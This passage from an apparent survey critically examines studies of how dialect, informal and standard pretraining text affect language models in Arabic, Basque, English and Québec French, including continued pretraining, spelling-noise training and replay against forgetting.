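The shared tokenizer may also have helped the standard model. Inoue and colleagues built its vocabulary from all 167 gigabytes, a third of which is dialect, so even the model that never trained on the dialect corpus had a vocabulary partly fitted to it. A developer with only standard text would not have that vocabulary. Sharing the tokenizer is the right choice for measuring the effect of pretraining text alone, but it leaves out any harm from building a tokenizer with little dialect text.

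The tests are a weak measure of understanding because none requires a model to work out what a dialect sentence means. Three of the five involve identifying which variety a text is in, which a model can often do from a few typical words, and the two tagging tests leave little room for improvement.

The dialect corpus includes text from the collections behind four of the five dialect tests (Gumar, NADI and both MADAR tests), so some test text may have appeared in training. Any overlap should have favoured the dialect model, but it still didn't beat the standard one.

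### Closeness and size

Inoue and colleagues conclude that closely matching the variety of the pretraining text to that of the task matters more than the amount of text. Their results support this for standard and classical Arabic. Expanding the standard Arabic corpus from 6 to 107 gigabytes raised the average score across all 12 datasets by only 0.6 points. Replacing 54 gigabytes of standard text with 54 gigabytes of dialect text lowered the average score on standard Arabic tests by 2.9 points.

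On classical poetry, the model trained on 6 gigabytes of classical Arabic scored 80.9. The model trained on 6 gigabytes of standard Arabic scored 79.8, and the one trained on 107 gigabytes of standard Arabic did no better. The lead is only about a point, but the test has about 174,000 items, so it is unlikely to come from chance in which items were included. The five models trained on standard Arabic also scored within 0.3 points of each other.

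The conclusion doesn't hold for dialect, where the corpus closest to the tests gave the lower average, even at equal size. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that the standard model may have had an advantage because its corpus was twice as large as the dialect one. But halving the standard corpus lowered scores on the dialect tests by only 0.2 points, so size explains little of the standard model's lead. The results best support a narrower claim, that matching the variety helped where it had a settled written form and that mixing in dialect didn't lower dialect scores.

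### A billion Arabic tweets

A second pair of Arabic models seems to show a larger benefit from informal text, but the two models differ in much more than their corpora. Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi (2021, *ARBERT & MARBERT*) trained ARBERT on 61 gigabytes of books, news, Wikipedia and web pages in standard Arabic. They trained MARBERT on 128 gigabytes of text from a billion tweets, which contain both standard Arabic and many dialects. MARBERT trained for 17 million steps and ARBERT for 8 million. They also trained ARBERT, but not MARBERT, to judge whether one passage follows another, a task that makes little sense for tweets.

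MARBERT did better on seven of the eight dialect identification tests and on seven of eight tests of "social meaning", such as detecting sarcasm, hate speech or a writer's age. ARBERT did better on all five topic classification tests and on every question-answering set. ARBERT was also better at recognising names in three news datasets and a fourth standard one, but MARBERT was better on tweets, scoring 66.7 to ARBERT's 59.2.

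Register could explain this pattern at least as well as dialect. Many of the tests on which MARBERT led consist of social media posts, and a model trained on a billion tweets has learned hashtags, emoticons and abbreviations along with dialect. Subject matter may explain part of ARBERT's lead in question answering, since some of the questions come from Wikipedia, which was in ARBERT's corpus but not MARBERT's.

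Inoue and colleagues later tested MARBERT and ARBERT under their own fine-tuning settings, and MARBERT's advantage shrank. On NADI, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues had reported 29.1 for MARBERT and 22.6 for ARBERT, while Inoue and colleagues got 27.0 and 24.6. Averaged over the five dialect tests, MARBERT scored 74.3 and ARBERT 73.6. AraBERT v0.2, trained on 77 gigabytes of standard Arabic with no tweets, scored 74.2, about the same as MARBERT, which was trained only on tweets. However, neither the comparison between these models nor the tests are controlled for register.

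### Basque in three sizes

Basque had no standard written form until the late twentieth century, so older books follow the grammar and spelling of their authors' dialects. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) built a "diverse" corpus from 21 million words of such books, dating from the sixteenth century to 1975, and 188 million words of social media posts. Their standard corpus has 1.22 billion words of news, Wikipedia, web pages and some literature. They trained models with RoBERTa's architecture in three sizes on each corpus and on both together, nine in total.

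The "diverse" corpus varies in much more than dialect. Its posts contain slang, playful spellings and switches between languages, and its books add centuries of language change. Some of the corpus is also standard. Azurmendi and colleagues used a classifier to label each sentence as standard or not, and it marked as non-standard 14% of the sentences in the average social media document and 73% of those in the average old book. If those averages also hold for words, the experiment tests a modest increase in non-standard text, from 1.4% of the standard corpus to roughly 5% of the combined training text, which contains the posts twice.

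The diverse corpus is also smaller, with about a sixth as many words as the standard one. The fraction rises to about a third in training because Azurmendi and colleagues included the social media posts twice, once in chronological order and once grouped by author. They trained each model for up to 100 passes over its corpus, so a model with more text could have had more training steps.

Each corpus also had its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The standard tokenizer produced 1.29 tokens per word on standard text and 1.62 on diverse text. The tokenizer built from both corpora was considerably better on diverse text, at 1.45, and almost as good on standard text, at 1.30. Any gain in the Basque combined model could therefore come from better splits, the extra pretraining text, or both. CAMeLBERT's shared tokenizer removes this factor.

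Diverse text also made training less stable. With settings from an earlier standard Basque model, the gradients often exploded, meaning that the parameter updates grew until training broke down. Azurmendi and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, until this stopped, and found that more diverse corpora needed lower rates. To keep the comparison fair, they used the same reduced rates for all three corpora. But training on the standard corpus would have been stable at higher rates, so the standard models may be worse than they could have been. Tuning the rate separately for each corpus would instead show how good a model each corpus can produce.

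### Where the Basque gains came from

Azurmendi and colleagues fine-tuned every model three times on each of 15 tests, nine of which they classed as standard and six as diverse. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Tests | Standard corpus | Diverse corpus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 51 million parameters | Standard | 74.1 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| | Diverse | 70.3 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Base, 124 million | Standard | 75.3 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
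| | Diverse | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| Large, 355 million | Standard | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| | Diverse | 73.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, models trained on both kinds of text consistently outperform those trained on standard text alone, but the table clearly shows this only for the large model. The medium model trained on both did worse on standard tests and slightly better on diverse ones, and the base model scored almost the same with either corpus.

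Even for the large model, the whole gain on standard text came from one test, coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing. That score rose from 58.0 to 69.7, while the average over the other eight tests fell from 79.2 to 78.9. The coreference scores look erratic, because the models trained on standard text did worse as they got larger, from 64.5 for the medium model to 58.0 for the large one. It would be risky to conclude that diverse text improves standard Basque, although it seems to have done little harm.

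On the diverse tests, the large combined model gained between 0.2 and 1.6 points on each of the four social media tasks and 0.5 points on tagging historical text, but it lost 1.2 points on the only test of present-day regional dialects. The gains are small for the size of the tests. For example, the test of attitudes to vaccination has 312 items, so its gain of 1.5 points is about five answers.

Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from diversity. Their conclusion is plausible, because a larger model has more parameters available for rare patterns, but the evidence is weak. The gains on diverse tests were 0.3, 0.0 and 0.6 points for the smallest, middle and largest models, and each model had only one pretraining run.

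### Inference in three Basque dialects

The regional dialect test, a Basque version of MNLI, is the part of the Basque study closest to the dialect gap in English. Native speakers wrote 621 test items in standard Basque, and researchers adapted them into the Western, Central and Navarrese dialects, which gave 894 items. The items aren't matched one to one, but they share a source, so the difference between the accuracy scores, given in percent, is close to a true dialect gap.

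| Model | Corpus | Standard Basque | Dialects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Standard | 67.31 | 65.21 | 2.10 |
| | Both | 66.51 | 62.30 | 4.21 |
| Base | Standard | 71.28 | 68.05 | 3.23 |
| | Both | 67.95 | 64.91 | 3.04 |
| Large | Standard | 74.93 | 74.05 | 0.88 |
| | Both | 72.79 | 72.82 | −0.03 |

Adding diverse text lowered the dialect score at every model size. It removed the gap in the large model, but only because the standard score fell more (2.1 points) than the dialect score (1.2 points). In the medium model, the gap doubled.

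The study also gives the large models' accuracy for each dialect.

| Corpus | Central | Western | Navarrese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.47 | 72.50 | 69.84 |
| Diverse | 64.64 | 58.75 | 61.90 |
| Both | 75.13 | 72.08 | 66.67 |

Azurmendi and colleagues note that the standard and combined models do best on Central, the dialect nearest to standard Basque. The combined model's largest drop relative to the standard model is 3.2 points on Navarrese, which is probably only two questions. The published percentages exactly match sets of 591 Central, 240 Western and 63 Navarrese items, which add up to the full 894. On those counts, the combined model got two fewer Central answers right than the standard model, one fewer Western and two fewer Navarrese. Adding diverse text brought no gain, but these differences are too small to show that it did damage.

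The model trained only on diverse text scored about 10 points lower than the standard model on both the dialect and the standard items, so dialect doesn't explain its lower scores. Old books and short posts may not contain enough connected modern prose to prepare a model for this kind of reasoning, and the corpus was also small.

Azurmendi and colleagues attribute the missing gain to fine-tuning. The inference models were fine-tuned on 392,000 labelled examples, machine-translated from English into standard Basque. Across their tests, diverse pretraining helped most when labelled data was scarce. Abundant fine-tuning data could make the details of pretraining matter less, or it could teach the model to depend on standard wording, as may have happened with RoBERTa on MNLI. Either way, fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of standard examples may hide a benefit that pretraining did produce.

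The historical tagging test is a second near-parallel comparison because it uses the same sentences in their original spelling and in a modernised version. The large model's scores on the two versions differed by 3.1 points when it was pretrained on the standard corpus and by 3.4 with both corpora. Here the model pretrained on both corpora did better on each version, by 0.8 points on one and 0.5 on the other. The models were fine-tuned on labelled examples in the matching spelling, so they had practice with old forms, whereas the inference test includes no such practice with dialects.

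### English models trained on informal text

The shortage of text may explain why there are no similar studies for English. Painter and colleagues got about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, enough to adapt an existing model but only about a two-hundredth of BERT's training text.

Matched corpora exist for English registers. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) pairs the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a collection of child-directed speech, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and other text, matched in size at 10 million and at 37 million words. The comparison is between formal articles and mostly conversational language from a century later, and it includes no dialect condition.

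Tweets are the most accessible large source of informal English. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020) trained BERTweet with RoBERTa's method on about 850 million English tweets (80 gigabytes). It did better than RoBERTa-base on all seven of their tweet datasets, by 1.4 to 4.3 points, although RoBERTa was trained on twice as much text. BERTweet also had its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens and trained on passages of at most 128 tokens, so the gains can't be attributed to the tweets alone. The comparison includes no standard text, on which RoBERTa might have done better.

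In *TweetEval*, Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) trained a model with RoBERTa's architecture from scratch on 60 million tweets, or 3.6 gigabytes. It averaged 61.0 over seven tweet classification tasks, against 61.3 for the original RoBERTa-base, which was trained on 160 gigabytes of text. The averages were close only because the tweet model led by 9.9 points on irony detection. RoBERTa-base led by an average of 2 points on the other six tasks. RoBERTa-base's tokenizer was hardly a handicap, because a tokenizer built from tweets split them into only 0.5% to 6.8% fewer tokens, depending on the task.

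Neither study tested dialect, but BERTweet's corpus may contain far more AAE than RoBERTa's. In the American tweets that Blodgett and colleagues studied, 1.4% came from users with the strongest AAE alignment. If that held for BERTweet's corpus, it would include about 12 million such tweets, or 300 million tokens. The true figure is probably lower, because the corpus isn't limited to the United States and Nguyen and colleagues selected it with an automatic language detector, and such detectors can reject AAE. Comparing BERTweet and RoBERTa-base on the standard and AAE versions of GLUE would require only fine-tuning. A smaller gap between the two versions for BERTweet would suggest that pretraining on more AAE helps, though the comparison wouldn't separate the effect of dialect from those of register and tokenizer.

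### Removing text from an English corpus

The closest English experiment with a fixed design removed text from the training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained next-word models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of C4 without the pages that a classifier rated as possibly toxic. The models had the same architecture and number of training steps. The mildest filter kept 85% of the documents and the strictest kept 22%.

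They then measured loss on 10,000 tweets classed as AAE and 10,000 classed as white-aligned. The model trained on unfiltered C4 had a loss of 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the others, so its perplexity was about twice as high on the AAE tweets. Filtering raised the loss on both groups, but more on the AAE tweets. Welbl and colleagues suggest that the difference before filtering arises because C4 contains little AAE. They also found that the toxicity classifier was more likely to flag AAE tweets.

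This is evidence that the choice of training text can widen a difference between dialects without a change in architecture. It doesn't show that removing AAE caused the widening. The strictest filter raised the loss by 34% on the C4 pages rated most toxic and by 7% on those rated least toxic. If the AAE tweets contained more swearing or hostile exchanges, their loss would have risen more even if the filter had removed no AAE. The filtered corpora were also smaller, and Welbl and colleagues didn't train a model on a random sample of the same size.

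The two sets of tweets differ in subject as well as dialect, and loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Removal also doesn't show how much a model would improve if developers added AAE, which is the change they would want. A model could get much worse when AAE falls from very little to almost nothing and still improve only modestly when developers add more.

### Word vectors from regional Englishes

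Dunn's word embeddings for North America, Europe, Africa and South Asia are the clearest evidence in English that regional text changes what a model learns. Two sets of embeddings trained on the same region shared 71.5% to 74.1% of a word's nearest neighbours, averaged over 16,812 words, while sets trained on different regions shared 19.7% to 26.8%. The regional differences are therefore far larger than the variation between training runs.

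Those differences don't simply reflect distance from standard English. North America and Europe, where most writing on the web follows an established standard, shared only 26.8% of their neighbours, not much more than the 22.0% shared by North America and South Asia. Words for particular things, such as "cookie", varied more than abstract ones. Among parts of speech, names varied most and function words like "of" varied least. This again suggests that much of the variation is in subject matter.

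About 40% of the words in the African corpus come from Gabon and Mali, where English isn't an official language, so the corpus may be a poor guide to the English of Nigeria or Kenya.

The embeddings are much simpler than RoBERTa. Each word has one vector whatever the sentence, so they can't represent a construction such as the habitual "be" in context. Dunn also didn't test them on sentiment, inference or question answering. The different neighbours for "queue" in South Asian and North American text show that the embeddings learned different associations from the two corpora, but not that the South Asian embeddings would produce more correct answers on South Asian English.

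## Continuing the pretraining of an existing model

Training from scratch takes billions of tokens, more than are available in most dialects. Continued pretraining needs far fewer. A developer takes a finished model and trains it further on the same word-prediction task, using dialect text. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) continued RoBERTa's pretraining because it was unclear whether the model's original 160 gigabytes of text covered most of the variation in English. According to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which adapts open models to African languages, continued pretraining is still a primary way to adapt a model to a language that was scarce in its original training text.

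Continued pretraining has had mixed results on dialects. In the best-controlled study, extra training on Québec French helped the weakest of nine models a lot but made the two strongest worse at Québec idioms. In a study of 18 kinds of English, the training narrowed the dialect gap but lowered scores on both standard English and African American English. Further training on standard German, with no dialect added on purpose, raised accuracy on German dialects, so a gain after dialect training doesn't prove that the dialect data caused it.

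The method is cheap. Srivastava and Chiang needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each run on a 7-billion-parameter model. They and the Québec researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that share a short side of length $r$, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. With $r = 32$, as in the nine-model study, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million fixed weights and only 262,000 trainable weights. A small correction limits the damage to what the model has already learned, but also limits what it can learn from the new data.

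The developer has to decide whether the model needs the training, which text to use and how much, how to keep the model from forgetting, and how to tell whether the training worked.

### Whether the model needs it

For *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), researchers at Concordia and Laval universities trained nine next-word models on Québec French. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each one in three runs with different random seeds, using exactly 30 million tokens per run.

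The main test uses idioms. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, took 4,633 Québec expressions from dictionaries and a website. One is "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" (literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire"), which means "brace yourself". The model has to pick the right definition from ten options, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the nine wrong ones. Random guessing would get about 10% right. A companion test has 4,938 expressions from the French of France. Of 111 models, 73 did significantly worse on the Québec idioms and 10 did significantly better. The two sets don't contain matching idioms, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

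The table gives each model's score on Québec idioms before and after training on formal Québec text, from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | 35.7 | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | 31.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | 32.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | 34.1 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | 33.1 | +0.1 |
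| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | 35.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 34.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | 36.9 | −2.2 |

The researchers conclude that only weak models benefit. That pattern depends on the top row and the bottom two, since the six models in between gained 0.1 to 1.5 points in no particular order. CroissantLLM is also unusual because its developers trained it on French and English together, so it may have absorbed more French text because of that background and not because it started out weak.

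Qwen2.5 14B scored 39.1, missing most of the idioms, so the strong models still had room to improve. The researchers suggest that 30 million tokens were too few to change what these models had already learned. They also note that they used the same LoRA setting throughout, which makes small updates, so their results may understate how much larger models could gain.

The unadapted 14-billion-parameter model beat all nine adapted ones. A developer who can run a stronger model may gain more by switching to it than by adapting a weak one. Adaptation looks better when memory is limited. After adaptation, CroissantLLM matched the unadapted Llama 3.1 8B, which is six times its size.

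In an earlier study, *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained three models on 86 million tokens of Québec French and reported that only a large model could learn the dialect without losing general ability. The models' scores are too low to support that. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.8 to 8.9 on the idioms, which is still worse than guessing. On a grammar test with two options per question, the same model scored 32.44 before training, after three passes over the corpus and after six. Always picking the same option also scores exactly 32.44, so the model's answers probably didn't depend on the sentences. The 2026 study instead compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two sentences, and CroissantLLM scored 89.2 on a larger set of the same questions.

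### Formal text, informal text and old novels

Québec's dialect would be expected to appear in informal text. The researchers had 34 million tokens of informal Québec text, mostly from a web forum, with the rest from social media comments and transcribed speech. They also had 52 million tokens of formal text from Wikipedia articles about Québec, the newspaper *Le Soleil*, and out-of-copyright Québec literature from 1800 to 1960. They trained CroissantLLM on different mixtures of the two. The literary token count for the 60-million-token run is based on the assumption that the run kept the proportions of the smaller mixture.

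| Training text | Literary tokens (millions) | Québec idioms | Reading comprehension | Perplexity on Québec text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 56.2 | 17.2 |
| Formal only | 8.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 15.6 |
| 75% formal | 6.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 15.8 |
| Half formal, half informal | 4.4 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 16.0 |
| 25% formal | 2.2 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 16.3 |
| Informal only | 0 | 28.2 | 38.9 | 23.2 |
| Half and half, 60 million tokens | 8.8 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 15.7 |
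| All sources except literature | 0 | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.5 |

Continued pretraining on formal text raised CroissantLLM's idiom score by 8.2 points, while informal text raised it by 0.7. The cause seems to be the literature in the formal text rather than its formality. Training on a sample of the whole corpus raised the score by 6.2 points to 33.7, but the score reached only 28.3 when the sample left out literature. Leaving out Wikipedia, which is twice as large as the literature, changed the score by 0.1. Every run with at least 2.2 million literary tokens scored between 32.2 and 35.7, and the two runs with none scored about 28.

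The researchers hypothesize that older books contain the traditional expressions in the test, which came mostly from dictionaries of Québec idioms and proverbs. If so, the books suit this particular test, and a test of current forum slang could well favour the forum text. More generally, training text has to contain the particular forms a developer wants the model to learn, and a label such as "Québec French" doesn't guarantee that it does.

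Informal text made the other models worse at Québec idioms, lowering the score in eight of the nine by 3.3 to 7.8 points. It raised the score on idioms from France in all nine, by 2.2 to 6.6 points. The researchers argue that the models' knowledge must have changed, because the two tests have the same format. But a model's score depends on the probability it assigns to each definition, and the correct definitions in the two tests come from different dictionaries. Training that made one dictionary's style more probable could also move the two scores in opposite directions.

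Someone who tested a model trained on informal text only on French from France would have judged it a success. The same could happen with English if a developer trained a model on Indian forum posts and then tested it only on American idioms.

Grammar scores hardly changed, moving by at most 2.0 points on the Québec test. That test follows official guidelines and counts common Québec errors and borrowings from English as wrong, so a model that learned the grammar of everyday speech would lose points. The CoLA task used to evaluate RoBERTa has the same weakness because it tests standard grammar. The study therefore provides evidence about idioms but very little about whether continued pretraining can teach something like the habitual "be".

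### Standard text with spelling mistakes

Srivastava and Chiang trained Llama 2 7B further on mostly standard German, Italian and Arabic web pages, and their runs show how much a model can gain without dialect text. In some runs, a program added random spelling errors. It left half of the documents unchanged, picked a random error rate for each of the others, and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped a letter in each chosen word. On average, this altered about a quarter of the words.

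The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier trained on standard German requests to recognise what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. The test has 500 requests in each variety.

| Variety of the requests | No further training | Unaltered standard text | Standard text with spelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Bavarian | 62.8 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
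| South Tyrolean | 67.6 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Swiss German | 53.0 | 51.9 | 60.0 |
| Average of the three dialects | 61.1 | 65.4 | 71.2 |

Training on noisy text raised dialect accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 4.3 for unaltered text. Noisy text also narrowed the gap between standard German and the dialects from 33.1 points to 24.3, with no loss of accuracy on standard German. Ordinary web pages raised Bavarian accuracy by 9 points. If the researchers had seen the same gain after training on a Bavarian corpus, they might have attributed it to the Bavarian text.

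Unaltered German text probably helped because Llama 2 had seen relatively little German. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with Qwen2 7B, which had more multilingual training, unaltered text added only 1.7 points on the dialects, and noisy text added 8.4. The gain from unaltered text should be smaller still when developers start from an English model, which has already seen a great deal of standard English. Unaltered text lowered Qwen2's accuracy at finding names in Egyptian Arabic from 66.4 to 53.6, though this was a single run.

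The noise seems to work by making a model represent different spellings of a word more similarly. Srivastava and Chiang compared Llama 2's internal representations of matching standard and dialect sentences in German, on a scale where 1 is identical. Similarity rose from 0.78 before the additional training to 0.85 after training on plain text and 0.90 after training on noisy text. Across tasks and dialects, the models trained on noise improved most where this similarity rose most (a correlation of 0.81). Their improvement was unrelated to how well they predicted dialect text.

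Noisy text only helps with spelling differences, and the results by language fit that. Arabic dialects break into about as many tokens as standard Arabic, and on Arabic the noisy text was hardly better than plain text on two tests and worse on the third. Changes modelled on real sound correspondences between standard and dialect did worse than random errors on German requests (67.4), so the noise didn't need to resemble the dialect.

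Random typos can't teach a model a word such as "tuque", or an idiom, that is missing from its training data. Most of the Québec text didn't help much with idioms either. Without the literature, 30 million tokens of Québec writing raised the idiom score by only 0.8 points. A developer who wants a model to handle unfamiliar spellings can therefore start with altered standard text, which is unlimited, and save the scarce dialect text for vocabulary and idioms.

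The question is still open for grammar, because none of these runs used real dialect text for comparison and none was in English. AAE might benefit less than German dialects, because its difficulty for large models goes beyond unusual spelling. It lowered their accuracy more than typos did in tests by Lin and colleagues and by Yang.

### How much text

The Québec corpus is very small compared with those in other adaptation projects listed by Khan and colleagues, which used between 340 million tokens, for Galician, and more than 600 billion, for Arabic. Those projects taught models a whole language, or one they knew poorly, while a model that already knows standard French has less to learn from Québec text.

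Doubling the half-and-half mixture from 30 to 60 million tokens raised CroissantLLM's idiom score by 0.1 points, and the researchers conclude that composition matters more than volume. The doubled mixture had as many literary tokens as the formal-only corpus, about 8.8 million, yet scored 1.9 points lower. The informal text mixed with the novels may have offset some of their effect. But this was one doubling of one corpus in one small model, so it doesn't show that ten times as many novels would add nothing.

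A much smaller amount of dialect text appeared to work in Arabic. Sarkar, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Data Efficient Continual Pre-training for Robustness to Dialectal Variance*, trained a four-layer BERT on 326 million sentences of mostly standard Arabic. They then continued pretraining it on 102,000 sentences of Egyptian Arabic, 0.03% of the first corpus. Its average score over eight tests rose from 69.0 to 72.9. The same step added only 0.4 points to a model that started from multilingual BERT.

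More than half of the larger gain came from one test, in which the model rates how positive or negative a tweet is. That score rose from 51.7 to 69.7. The score for identifying a sentence's dialect stayed at 55.84, while the score for matching questions, which the researchers class as non-dialectal, rose by 4.4 points. This pattern would be surprising if the model had mainly learned Egyptian. Sarkar and colleagues didn't do a comparison run with 102,000 more sentences of standard Arabic, so the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

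The tokenizer may also be a cause, since the model used multilingual BERT's vocabulary. Sarkar and colleagues trained an otherwise similar model with a vocabulary built for Arabic, and it scored 74.4 on the tweet test without the extra Egyptian text. Continued pretraining normally keeps the original tokenizer, so if a model splits dialect words badly, adding more text does not fix the splitting.

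Dialect text can also teach a model more per sentence if it comes with a location. In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict both the missing word and the longitude and latitude of the post at each masked word. One experiment used 80,000 tweets from Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. The comparison model trained on the same tweets with word prediction alone.

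Hofmann and colleagues tested whether each model could fill a gap with the right regional form of a word, for example "lijepo" or "lepo" ("nice"). Accuracy was 78.4% when the models were trained on word prediction alone and 87.0% when location was added to the training task. For regional vocabulary, such as the two words for "family", it rose from 87.2% to 91.3%. The training text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the task. The test covered whether models knew where a form belongs, not whether they understood it any better. The method would suit Indian or Nigerian English better than AAE, because AAE speakers live in the same cities as speakers of other varieties.

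### Limiting what the model forgets

A model that trains only on new text can get worse at what it did before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. CroissantLLM's score on French reading comprehension fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal Québec text, and every other mixture of Québec text lowered it by at least 10 points.

The fall is less dramatic than it looks. The test has 178 questions, half with the answer yes and half no, so guessing scores about 50 and giving the same answer every time scores 33.3. CroissantLLM began barely above 50 and ended near 33.3. It may have lost some comprehension, but it probably also started answering most questions the same way. All three of Khan and colleagues' models also finished lower on this test, with scores of 32 to 39.

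The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the original kind of training text back in. If replay makes up a share $\rho$ of the tokens, the model minimises

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{dialect}} + \rho\,L_{\text{original}}$$

Any change that worsens the model's predictions on the old text now raises the loss. The Québec researchers replaced part of the half-and-half mixture with standard French and kept the total at 30 million tokens.

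| Share of replay | Québec idioms | Reading comprehension | Film-review sentiment | Perplexity on standard French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3 | 40.8 | 50.8 | 9.62 |
| 10% | 33.9 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 8.67 |
| 25% | 33.7 | 48.1 | 45.4 | 8.55 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 50.1 | 43.1 | 8.47 |

Replay didn't lower the score on idioms, even though the 50% run had only half as much Québec text. Reading comprehension recovered by 9.3 points, to about the level of guessing. A mixture of French and English did as well as French alone at 25%, so the model seems to have needed general text rather than standard French in particular. The score on film reviews fell by 7.7 points over the same range, and the experiment doesn't show why.

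Other recent work also found that a little replay helps a lot. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), models kept a substantial amount of their original knowledge with as little as 10% replay, and forgot less when the replayed text covered a wider range of facts. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of different sizes on three datasets in turn. Using 25% replay cut the average loss across the three datasets from 3.23 to 2.86 for a model with 99 million parameters, and from 1.47 to 1.08 for one with 6 billion.

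Replay requires suitable old text, which developers of open models often don't publish, though CroissantLLM's did. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) proposes having the model generate the text itself. In its simplest experiment, a network of 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers in sequence, including addition and sorting. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each old task collapsed when it learned the next. When the researchers mixed in examples that the network had generated, it forgot nothing. A tiny network that does arithmetic is very different from a chat model, but the method could be applied to any model whose weights are public. It might also work against dialect, because text that a model generates will mostly be standard English, and replaying it could reinforce the default that a developer is trying to weaken.

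### Judging whether it worked

Perplexity is the easiest measure of success because it needs no labelled test. It ranked the five Québec mixtures in the same order as the idiom test did, but the run without literature had the best perplexity of any CroissantLLM run (10.5) and nearly the worst idiom score (28.3). The researchers explain that removing the novels made the held-out text easier to predict. They had reserved 5% of each source for this measurement, so the novels apparently disappeared from the test along with the training text. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring every run on one fixed set of dialect text, but a low perplexity still wouldn't guarantee that the model understands the idioms in that text.

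Averages can mislead as well. The mean of the four standard French tests stayed near 38.8 at every level of replay, because the gain in reading comprehension and the loss on film reviews cancelled out. *Replay on Demand* (2026) uses a measure that prevents this. It sorts tests into four groups of abilities, takes the drop in each group relative to the original model, and counts any gain as zero:

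$$F = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4} \max\left(0,\; S_g^{\text{before}} - S_g^{\text{after}}\right)$$

An improvement in one group can't hide a loss in another, although tests within a group can still offset each other.

The dialect gap can also be misleading, as the DiaLLM results for Qwen3 showed earlier. Painter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B the same training as Qwen3, on 19.9 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, from Australian to Ugandan. The table compares all three models on GLUE and on VALUE, its AAE version.

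| Model | GLUE before | GLUE after | VALUE before | VALUE after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 59.1 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 10.0 | 8.3 |

The gap between standard English and AAE scores shrank by 1.7 to 3.5 points in all three models, but both scores fell in each model, so all three got worse for people who write in AAE. Gemma's ratio of AAE to standard scores also fell, from 0.841 to 0.836, so its gap narrowed in points but widened in relative terms.

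Several choices by Painter and colleagues may explain the losses. They mixed in no replay data, updated all of the weights instead of training a small correction, and used a learning rate ten times that of the Québec study. Their published settings also give 64,000 training steps of 512 sequences each, or 33 million sequences from a corpus of 20 million tokens. If those figures are right, the models read the same text a great many times.

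VALUE was a poor test of this training because the corpus has no AAE component, and its 637,000 tokens of American English are only 3% of the total. The corpus does cover Australian, Indian and British English. On sentiment analysis of reviews and comments from those countries, Qwen3 improved from 86.1 to 89.9, Llama barely changed and Gemma fell by 3 points. Each result comes from one run.

Painter and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on standard English instructions. Qwen3's VALUE score rose to 65.6, 9.5 points above where it started, but its GLUE score recovered only to 64.0. The study did not fine-tune the original Qwen3 on the same instructions, so it is unclear whether the dialect corpus contributed to the VALUE gain. Llama ended only 0.6 points above its starting VALUE score, and Gemma ended 9.1 points below its own.

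DiaLLM also has no run trained on the same amount of new standard text, a control that was informative in the German experiments. Neither Québec study has one. The closest is the Québec run without literature, in which general exposure to Québec French helped little with the idioms.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

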